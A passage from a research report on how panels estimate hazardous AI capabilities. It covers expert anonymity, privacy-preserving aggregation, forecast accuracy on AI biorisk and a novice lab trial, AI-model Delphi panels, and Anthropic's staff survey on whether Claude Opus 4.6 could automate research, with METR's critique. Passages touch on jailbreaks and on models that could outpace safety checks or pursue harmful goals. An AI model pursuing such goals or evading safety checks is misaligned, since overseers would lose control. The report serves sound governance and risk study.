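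### Anonymity towards the employer

The best evidence that anonymity can improve accuracy comes from stock analysts. Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* reports that when Thomson Reuters began hiding some analysts' names, their earnings forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts who were still named. The effect was stronger for analysts whom outsiders could not easily identify in other ways. It was also stronger where the brokerage firm had no existing investment-banking business with the company being forecast. Lin attributes the effect to weaker pressure from brokerage firms to please clients, but the last result fits that explanation only if the firms were trying to win new clients.

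An AI company's employee may face similar pressure if her estimate could delay a release. When the company runs the panel itself, the facilitator is her employer, so the company can protect her only by bringing in an outsider or making the answers untraceable. It then cannot promote people for being consistently right or question those whose estimates are careless.

### Anonymity towards the public

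Public exposure makes people prepare more and dissent less. Until 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates did not know that anyone kept transcripts of their meetings. The Federal Reserve then began to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares how newer and more experienced members changed. When discussing the economy, which members can prepare for, the newer ones used more numbers and covered more topics. When the committee turned to policy, they interjected less and used less dissenting language. They also gained influence over what their colleagues talked about, so Hansen and colleagues think the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. Newer members of a hazard panel might respond the same way, although losing a dissent is more serious if the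 dissenter is the only person with a certain piece of evidence.

Career concerns can also push people away from the consensus. Lamont's *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* found that economic forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became more established. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) found the opposite in an anonymous survey, but a difference in method may explain both results. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for publication. An AI expert who has given a newspaper an estimate of 5% may likewise repeat it in private.

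Not every expert wants anonymity. In an elicitation on environmental health, 15 experts wanted the report to acknowledge them and 4 preferred to be anonymous, according to *We're only in it for the knowledge?*. Three of those four were on the panel about phthalates, chemicals used in plastics, so the preference may depend on how contentious the subject is.

The public also needs to know about conflicts of interest. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) analyses a compromise in which each expert's answer is published under her name, but the public learns only how many experts lean each way because of financial or other ties, not who they are. In the paper's model, outsiders learn exactly as much about the truth this way as they would if every expert's ties were named, provided the experts behave the same in both cases. Publishing only the count also gives experts more reason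 to report evidence that goes against their interests. If everyone knows that an expert has industry money, they partly excuse her for siding with industry, so she has less to gain by doing otherwise. In a large panel where nearly everyone follows their leaning, the career reward for following the evidence instead is four times as large when nothing about ties is disclosed as when every expert's ties are named, and five times as large when only the count is published.

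The compromise fails when outsiders can infer a panellist's leanings from their affiliation, for example when the panellist works openly for an AI company. It may still be useful for less visible interests, such as shares or past consulting. The main results assume that the truth eventually becomes public, but Lukyanov and Salakhov show that a weaker form of the incentive can remain even if it does not.

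### Working out who said what

Many panels publish a list of members and a combined answer without saying who gave which number. This may not protect anyone. Suppose five experts have an average of 20%. One leaves, and the other four, who keep their answers, average 10%. The five answers added up to 100 and the four add up to 40, so the expert who left said 60%. In general, if the averages before and after are $m_n$ and $m_{n-1}$, her answer was

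$$x = n\,m_n - (n-1)\,m_{n-1}.$$

Rounding the averages gives only limited protection. If the facilitator rounds both to the nearest whole percentage, we still know that she said between 55.5% and 64.5%. Rounding to the nearest five points widens this to between 37.5% and 82.5%, which still shows that she was the alarmed one. Even if nobody leaves, any four members can work out the fifth's answer by comparing notes and subtracting their own answers from the first total.

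An unusual answer can reveal who gave it, even when names are withheld. The Federal Reserve publishes its officials' interest-rate projections without names. MNI's *Fed Cuts 25BPS, Sees 2 More '25 Cuts; Miran Dissents* shows that in September 2025, eighteen officials wanted between zero and three quarter-point cuts that year, and one apparently wanted six. Kitco's *Miran's Fed dissent makes a splash, fails to sway the outcome* (2025) reports that analysts had no doubt the outlier was Stephen Miran, a new governor who had just voted publicly for a larger cut. An expert panel that publishes its full range of answers likewise risks identifying its most alarmed member.

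Written rationales are even more likely to reveal who wrote them. In older experiments, people guessing who wrote anonymous comments did better than chance but were mostly wrong. AI systems are much better at it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their real identities. With direct identifiers removed from their profiles, the agent identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars each. Given partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, it appears to have identified nine.

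Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the forum users were easier to identify than people who try to hide. But someone trying to identify a panellist may have only ten candidates, most of whom will have published on the subject. The facilitator can paraphrase every rationale to disguise its style, though the content may still point to one person's speciality, and the paraphrase may lose an important qualification.

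### When the result reveals the secret

A published estimate can also reveal the evidence behind it. Suppose a panel publishes 10% for an attack, hears a closed briefing and then publishes 40%. A reader who knows about the briefing can infer that it was alarming and, by the same arithmetic as for a single expert, that it multiplied the panel's odds by six. If the panel has separate questions for RSA and for the P-256 curve, and only the second estimate jumps, the reader also learns which one seems more vulnerable than the panel had thought. An attacker may also infer from an unchanged estimate that the defenders have found nothing.

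Publishing on a fixed timetable makes it harder to connect a jump in the estimate with one briefing, provided that other relevant events have happened since the last publication. Broad bands, such as "below 10%", hide small changes but draw attention to those that cross a boundary. Withholding the result only after alarming briefings doesn't help, because readers will learn that a missing result means alarming evidence. The facilitator should therefore decide what to publish, and when, before anyone hears the evidence.

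### Pseudonyms that carry a record

A lasting pseudonym lets an expert build a track record without giving her name. On the Social Science Prediction Platform (2025), where people forecast the results of studies, the most prolific forecaster in August 2025 appeared only as "Anonymous", with 647 predictions across 80 studies. Records like this can earn trust. *Anonymous Equity Research* (Dyer and Kim, 2021) found that share prices react less to anonymous research than to signed research, but that the difference disappears as authors develop a reputation for quality.

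Usually someone keeps a list linking pseudonyms to people, and the experts have to trust that person. *The Airman's Edge Project*, on suicide prevention in the military, describes a way to link one person's answers over time without a list, using codes that respondents generate from their answers to personal questions. Such codes have matched up to 92.7% of responses, leaving about one in fourteen unmatched even in the best case. On a panel of ten colleagues, a facilitator who knows their birthplaces or their mothers' names might also work out the codes.

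Keeping a record under one pseudonym weakens anonymity, because anyone who works out who gave one answer knows who gave all of them. If nobody keeps a list matching pseudonyms to names, an expert with a bad record can also discard her pseudonym and start again. A long history of accurate forecasts doesn't show whether an expert owns shares in the company she is judging.

### Adding up answers that nobody sees

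Secure computation lets a panel calculate its total without anyone, including the facilitator, seeing an individual answer. In the simplest version, each expert splits her answer into random numbers, keeps one and sends one to each colleague. Take three experts who answer 5%, 10% and 60%, and who keep only the last three digits of every sum:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum, last three digits |
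|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A (5%) | 412 | 731 | 862 | 005 |
| Expert B (10%) | 95 | 308 | 607 | 010 |
| Expert C (60%) | 540 | 229 | 291 | 060 |
| Announced totals | 047 | 268 | 760 | 075 |

A receives 95 from B and 540 from C, which look like random numbers. Each expert adds up the shares she holds and announces only the total. The three totals add up to 75, so the average is 25%.

The method hides each expert's answer during the calculation, but the result can still reveal it. A and B can add their own answers, subtract that sum (15) from the total (75) and find that C said 60%. If one expert leaves and the others repeat the calculation with the same answers, the difference between the two totals still reveals what that expert said. Mistakes also become harder to catch, because nobody will notice if an expert types 6 when she means 60. More elaborate versions can reject impossible answers,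 compute a median or apply seed weights, but the panel then has to trust more complicated software and get permission to run it wherever the secret file is kept.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy deals with the subtraction problem by adding random noise to the published result. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two panels $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one expert's answer, and any set of results $S$,

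$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D') \in S).$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, changing one expert's answer can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought the expert was equally likely to have answered 1% or 60% could be at most 73% sure of either answer after seeing the result.

The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails on both sides. Its scale $b$, which is also the average size of the error, is the most that one expert could change the result, divided by $\varepsilon$. An expert on a panel of $n$ who moves from 0% to 100% changes the mean by $100/n$ percentage points, so

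$$b = \frac{100}{n\,\varepsilon} \text{ percentage points}.$$

For a panel of ten with $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise shifts the published mean by an average of 10 percentage points, and by more than 30 points one time in twenty. If the panel's true mean is 1%, the published figure will be below zero 45% of the time and above 10% about 20% of the time. In the second case, a company that had promised to act at 10% would act only because of the noise.

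Reducing the average error to half a point would take 200 experts. Ten experts would need $\varepsilon = 20$, which lets one person's answer change the probability of a result by a factor of almost 500 million and so protects nobody. The facilitator could instead cap every answer at 10%, which reduces the average error to one point. That error is still as large as the estimate, and the cap hides how high any answer above 10% was, which is the warning the panel most needs to hear. For the five experts from earlier sections, one of whom said 60%, capping would lower the mean from 16.4% to 6.4% before any noise is added.

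Repetition weakens the protection further, because a reader can average several noisy results. To keep the same overall guarantee over four published rounds, a facilitator who divides it equally among them would have to add four times as much noise to each. The problem is severe in prediction markets, where prices change with every bet. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) offers a way to keep one-off wagers private. It also proves that, under general conditions, a market with an automated dealer cannot both limit the dealer's losses and protect its traders' privacy unless the privacy guarantee weakens extremely quickly as trades accumulate. A panel that updates its published estimate after every piece of news would have a similar problem.

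Noise can hide how much any one expert's estimate moved, but even a large amount does little to hide a secret that the whole panel shares. If all ten experts hear the same briefing and move from 10% to 40%, the published figure will still rise about 94% of the time with $\varepsilon = 1$.

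## How accurate have experts been about hazardous AI capabilities?

Experts' estimates of hazardous AI capabilities can be checked against only a few outcomes, and the best documented ones concern biology. AI matched leading virologists on a written test years earlier than specialists and skilled forecasters had expected. Forecasters later expected AI to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did.

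### A virology test that AI passed early

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 top generalist forecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The Institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments.

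Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. But the Institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also passed a second milestone, on long written answers about biological threats, which most experts had expected between 2030 and 2040. The specialists and the generalists had made broadly similar forecasts, and neither group was accurate.

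When the experts answered, o3 or something close to it may already have existed, so some of this error may have been about existing capabilities rather than future ones. If so, anyone who had seen a company's unpublished results had an advantage that forecasting skill could hardly make up for.

The Institute also asked experts to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team by early 2026, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

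Oddly, a model's passing a written test raised the estimate slightly more than a demonstrated ability to help half of all non-experts make a virus. This may be noise in the medians, or the experts may have thought a model that passed the test would also help skilled attackers. Either way, small differences between such conditional estimates probably mean little.

No one will be able to score these forecasts soon, either. A year without an epidemic is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%, so it would take about 190 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

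Another reason for caution is that people may not react to evidence as they forecast they would. In a later survey, after o3 had matched the virologists, the Institute asked a panel with a different mix of people how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. Some panelists may not have known about o3's result, or they may have taken the test less seriously once a model had passed it.

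### A trial with novices in a laboratory

That later survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on a set of tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time with the safety filters off. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks that resemble steps in building a virus.

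Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted them, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026). Here are their median forecasts, with the success rates that the trial's own planners had assumed when they chose its size:

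| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The forecasts for the group with AI were too high by more than chance can explain. If the true success rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the probability would have been about 0.3%. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% for the group without AI fits that group's result well.

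It is much less clear that the forecasters were wrong about uplift. The trial had only nine successes in total, so its 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, and includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on the individual tasks suggest that AI helped a little. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

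The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, but the ratio of their two medians was the closest to the actual ratio. Their main mistake was thinking that 30% of novices would succeed without AI. The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual virologists believed, but it suggests that a specialist can be badly wrong about how often novices succeed and less wrong about how much AI helps them.

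There were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters to see how much the results depended on who took part. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters gave the lowest medians and the virologists gave the highest.

The planners' figures deserve more attention than they have had. The planners had run pilot tests and consulted experts, yet their figures were further off than the median outsider's. Figures for planning a trial are not quite forecasts, since researchers have a reason to assume an effect large enough for their trial to detect. But the planners still overestimated how many novices would succeed, despite having the kind of private evidence that a company's own testers have.

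### How the trial changed estimates of risk

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The 15 who forecast the trial most accurately gave a somewhat lower median, 0.18%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate, the median fell to 0.10%.

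That is a small change after such a surprising result, but it is defensible because the question also covered accidental releases, many of which would have nothing to do with AI, and because people other than novices might cause an outbreak. But the forecasters' median probability for the outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

Their estimates were also much closer together the second time. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial's results and to the forecasters seeing each other's forecasts. Dalkey's experiments showed that seeing other people's numbers narrows a group's answers more than it improves them. What the forecasters learned from the trial may therefore explain only part of the new agreement.

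### Why experts erred in both directions

The errors may have gone in opposite directions because the forecasts were about different things. On the virology test, a model answers well-posed questions on its own. In the laboratory, the outcome also depended on whether a novice could ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and carry out the advice by hand. Experts write the questions for many biology tests in technical language that a beginner would not think to use.

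The participants' habits fit this account. Two fifths of those with AI never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI can bring people with limited training to expert level or beyond on computer-based biology tasks, where hands-on skill does not matter.

The number of steps also affects how accurate a forecast is. If a novice has a 65% chance at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 27%, which was the median forecast. At 37% for each task, it is only 5%. An expert who moderately overestimates the chance of success at each step will greatly overestimate the chance of completing them all, and the same is true of any hazard that requires an attacker to get several things right.

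Virologists may also have forgotten how hard the basics are for beginners. But they would have been right to expect some of the work to be easy, since growing cells was easier for novices than the planners had anticipated.

The errors may be connected. By the time they forecast the trial, many respondents could have heard that AI had beaten virologists on written tests, and they may have assumed that this ability would carry over to the laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in a post on the trial's lessons that current risk appears to be lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

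Experts do not always underestimate how fast AI test scores will rise. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their forecasts were very close on two of five tests, slightly too high on a coding test, and too low on the other two. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where they forecast a score of 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend, and some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. They were forecasting only a year ahead and had recent scores to start from, which probably made their task easier than the biologists'.

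The same people were less accurate in forecasting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

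Experts' apparent accuracy also depends on how the outcome is measured. The question about weapons depended on whether OpenAI would judge that its model gave meaningful help to people with basic training. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated that help, whereas the laboratory trial suggests that other forecasters overestimated it. A company's rating and a randomised trial are different measures of uplift, and an expert can predict one well and the other badly.

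### How far to trust specialists

The trial is a reason to include skilled forecasters on a panel, but not to leave out specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions from 2022 that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public but underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give subject knowledge and forecasting skill when predicting human-level AI. One laboratory trial is not enough to set those weights for hazard predictions either.

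It would make sense to ask each group for what it is more likely to know. A virologist can list the steps an attacker must complete and say which ones stop most people, and a forecaster may be better at turning that list into a probability. This is harder to arrange when the evidence is secret, because the people with clearances are likely to be specialists, officials and company staff. A facilitator who cannot get clearance for a forecaster could ask one for a base rate from public evidence before the specialists see the secret evidence.

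The facilitator also cannot correct the specialists' forecasts by a fixed amount. Experts underestimated AI on the virology test, but raising every forecast of the laboratory trial to compensate would have made those forecasts less accurate. It would be safer to ask separately what the model can do, what a particular kind of person can do with it, and whether such a person would try. Seed questions need to be separated in the same way.

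Even a good trial goes out of date quickly. METR notes that four new leading models came out while this one was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. Newer models give more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

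After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both forecasts are close to the 2025 result. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem in 2025, they may be too low, in which case the forecasters would have gone from overestimating AI's practical help to underestimating it.

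### Estimates that nobody can score yet

Larger surveys have asked about greater dangers, but most of their answers cannot yet be checked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi with 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. Between rounds, the experts saw the numbers and each other's reasons.

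On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if current practices continued. Their average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 was below 5%.

These figures cannot simply be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were the same few catastrophes under different names, the chance could be little more than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the risks are likely to be correlated.

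They also point out that their experts are not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so although the panel is large, the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Those raters may have chosen to work on a risk because it worried them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a May and June 2026 survey about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both the experts and the superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 16% to 18% by 2031.

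That is lower than the Delphi's 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the Delphi required a million deaths and the Institute only 50. The financial thresholds were the same. The Delphi also counted gradual harm and damage to institutions, which may explain part of the difference. The two surveys also used different panels. A government that had commissioned only one of them would have had little warning of how much the answer depends on the question and the panel.

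For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, the Institute asked experts to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030:

| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can test the forecasts in at most one of these rows, because only one kind of progress will happen. A few of the survey's other questions will have answers soon. Experts expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The actual figure could show whether the same experts are good at judging AI's practical effects, although forecasting fraud is very different from forecasting mass death.

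On another question, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Experts who foresaw that governments would intervene may therefore get no credit.

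### Panels made of AI models

AI models could replace the experts on a panel. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a language model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and ran a Delphi with them, using another copy as the facilitator.

Lorenz and Fritz checked the accuracy of these estimates using published results from three cybersecurity tests. They hid one AI system's score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores in a single round. With the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems.

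The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. On one test, they made their largest error when the hidden system was better than every system they had been shown, as a company's newest model usually is.

The most important result for secret evidence came when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the tests, leaving only the numbers. The correlation between the panel's guesses and the hidden scores fell to 0.30 on one test and became negative on the other two (−0.22 and −0.40). A negative correlation can arise when a panel has nothing to go on and guesses the average of the visible scores. Its guess will be slightly lower whenever the hidden score is high, because the average leaves that score out, so the negative figures don't mean the panel mistook high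 scores for low ones.

The panel regained most of its accuracy when it learned which AI systems it was judging. It seems to have relied mainly on what it already knew about them from public sources. An unreleased model has no public reputation, so a panel judging one would lack the information that helped most in these tests. The developer's secret file might replace that information, but nobody has shown that it would.

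Lorenz and Fritz also compared their AI panels with human ones. In an earlier study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, two groups of experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI help, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one group, and Claude's within about 13. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets, both AI panels gave about half the human median for the rise in sea level by 2050 under high warming. Agreement with experts is weak evidence of accuracy, given how the virology forecasts turned out.

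Five copies of one model provide much less independent evidence than five experts, because the copies share almost all their knowledge. In a study of ransomware, giving the same model different roles changed its first-round answers by only 2.4 percentage points, while different models in the same role differed by 4.8 points. After feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

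AI panels could do some things under secrecy that people cannot. An operator could run a model on an isolated computer, give it the restricted file, keep only its estimate and delete the rest. The model would not need a clearance in the ordinary sense and, unlike a person, would not retain the secret afterward. The operator could also run the panel with and without a particular document to see how much that document changed the answer, or give the panel two files that no human expert may read together.

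A company should not choose the model alone, since it would then be using its own model to judge a hazard in which it has a commercial interest. Outsiders could bring a model with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which they can run on their own machines. Two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the leading ones in the cybersecurity tests. But the company would still control what went into the file. Because a new run costs so little, the operator could also keep changing the prompt until the panel gave a convenient number, unless someone had fixed the prompt in advance.

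For now, the best use of AI panellists may be to test the questions before asking people. The briefing in the ransomware study gave the share of victims who paid (30%) and their average payment ($550,000). The question was about the amount paid by victims who did pay, but most of the AI panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and got answers from GPT-5.1 within 6% of the human median. A facilitator could test questions this way with made-up evidence, without showing the model anything secret.

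## How do AI companies use the secret judgements of their own staff?

AI companies have begun to rely on their employees' opinions because the newest models pass most of the tests that older models failed. The best documented case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic decided whether the model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher mainly by asking sixteen members of its technical staff. METR, the evaluation organisation from the last section, later examined that decision under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders know a good deal about how the survey worked and where it went wrong.

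### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic worries that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress until the company's safety checks no longer keep pace. When it released Opus 4.6, its policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to meet a certain security standard and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals.

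Anthropic had tested earlier models on research tasks, and their failures were good evidence that they could not do a researcher's job. Opus 4.6 passed most of these tasks. On one, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. Passing the tasks did not show that the model could do a researcher's job, so the tests had stopped being useful.

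Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether one of its models had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.) Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

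Anthropic then contacted the five whose answers implied more risk. Several had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with a "yes", for example that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or judged the model less capable on reflection. In the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could meet the threshold.

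Anthropic still called the case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models in the near future to cross the threshold. It also wrote the report on harmful goals that crossing the threshold would have required, so a "yes" from the staff would have changed little at that point.

Anthropic then used the same survey to support a larger claim. Its February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was "very low", and listed five sources of evidence. The model had passed or nearly passed two sets of research tasks, and it had fallen just short of a 50% pass mark on a coding test that measures something much narrower than research. Anthropic had little confidence in the fourth source, its measurements of the pace of progress. The conclusion therefore depended largely on the survey, which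 the report summarised in a table with the words "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". The report left out that five participants had first said otherwise, which was disclosed in the system card.

### What was wrong with the questionnaire

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes parts of the questionnaire, which Anthropic had shared privately. On the most important question, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the probability at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Sixteen people who all put it at 45% would therefore have produced the reassuring result of 0 out of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people give any percentage.

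The survey's wording also hinted at the expected answer. Its title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", named the stricter safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and Anthropic told respondents at the top that their answers would be one of its main inputs on that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to stating the survey's purpose, but thought that the title and opening might make reassuring answers somewhat more likely, and that the table's label might anchor respondents' answers.

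The questionnaire asked staff about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but the public risk report left out the word "modest". As a result, staff who had doubted that modest improvements would be enough appeared to have ruled out larger ones too.

METR was also uneasy about the follow-up, since employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. But following up only with the employees who worried biases the count even if nobody is pressured. If one in five people in each group had misread the question, that would be one of the five who worried and about two of the eleven who didn't, and Anthropic could discover only the mistake among those who worried.

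One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". Of the sixteen noes in the published result, eleven came from the questionnaire, four from the follow-up, and one was Anthropic's inference.

METR considered the small sample a lesser problem. If the sixteen had been a random sample of a large technical staff, their first answers would be consistent with 11% to 59% of the staff thinking that the model could meet the threshold. Even if all sixteen had sincerely answered no, that would be consistent with up to 17% of the staff thinking it could. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it would still measure only what the staff believed.

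Which staff a company asks also matters. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, but this time Anthropic included people in infrastructure and maintenance because it thought heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it. The new group's median estimate was that the model had raised their productivity by 100%, which was lower than in the surveys of heavy users. Their estimates were based partly on using versions before the final one. METR wanted Anthropic to describe what access each person had had, and for how long.

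METR is sceptical that even experienced users can judge AI's effect on their work, because of its own randomised trials. In the best known, in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. This suggests that answers like those in Anthropic's staff survey are weak evidence either way, particularly about what a model could do with three more months of work on its tools. It does not suggest that the survey was too reassuring, because staff who made the same error would overrate the model.

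### The position of an employee

Anthropic's respondents were not anonymous to their employer, which knew whom to contact afterwards, so they may have felt the same pressure towards optimism as the named stock analysts in an earlier section. An employee probably owns shares in the company, and her colleagues have spent months working on the model. She may also be asked to explain her estimate if it is high, but not if it is low.

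Other incentives point the opposite way. Some people join Anthropic because they fear AI, and they may be quick to see danger. A researcher who helped build the model may also like to think it is as good as a colleague. The published results do not show which motive was strongest, or whether any changed an answer.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to give staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These measures help an employee who has seen a breach more than one who thinks a probability is 30% when everyone around her says 5%, because a disagreement about a probability isn't a breach she can report.

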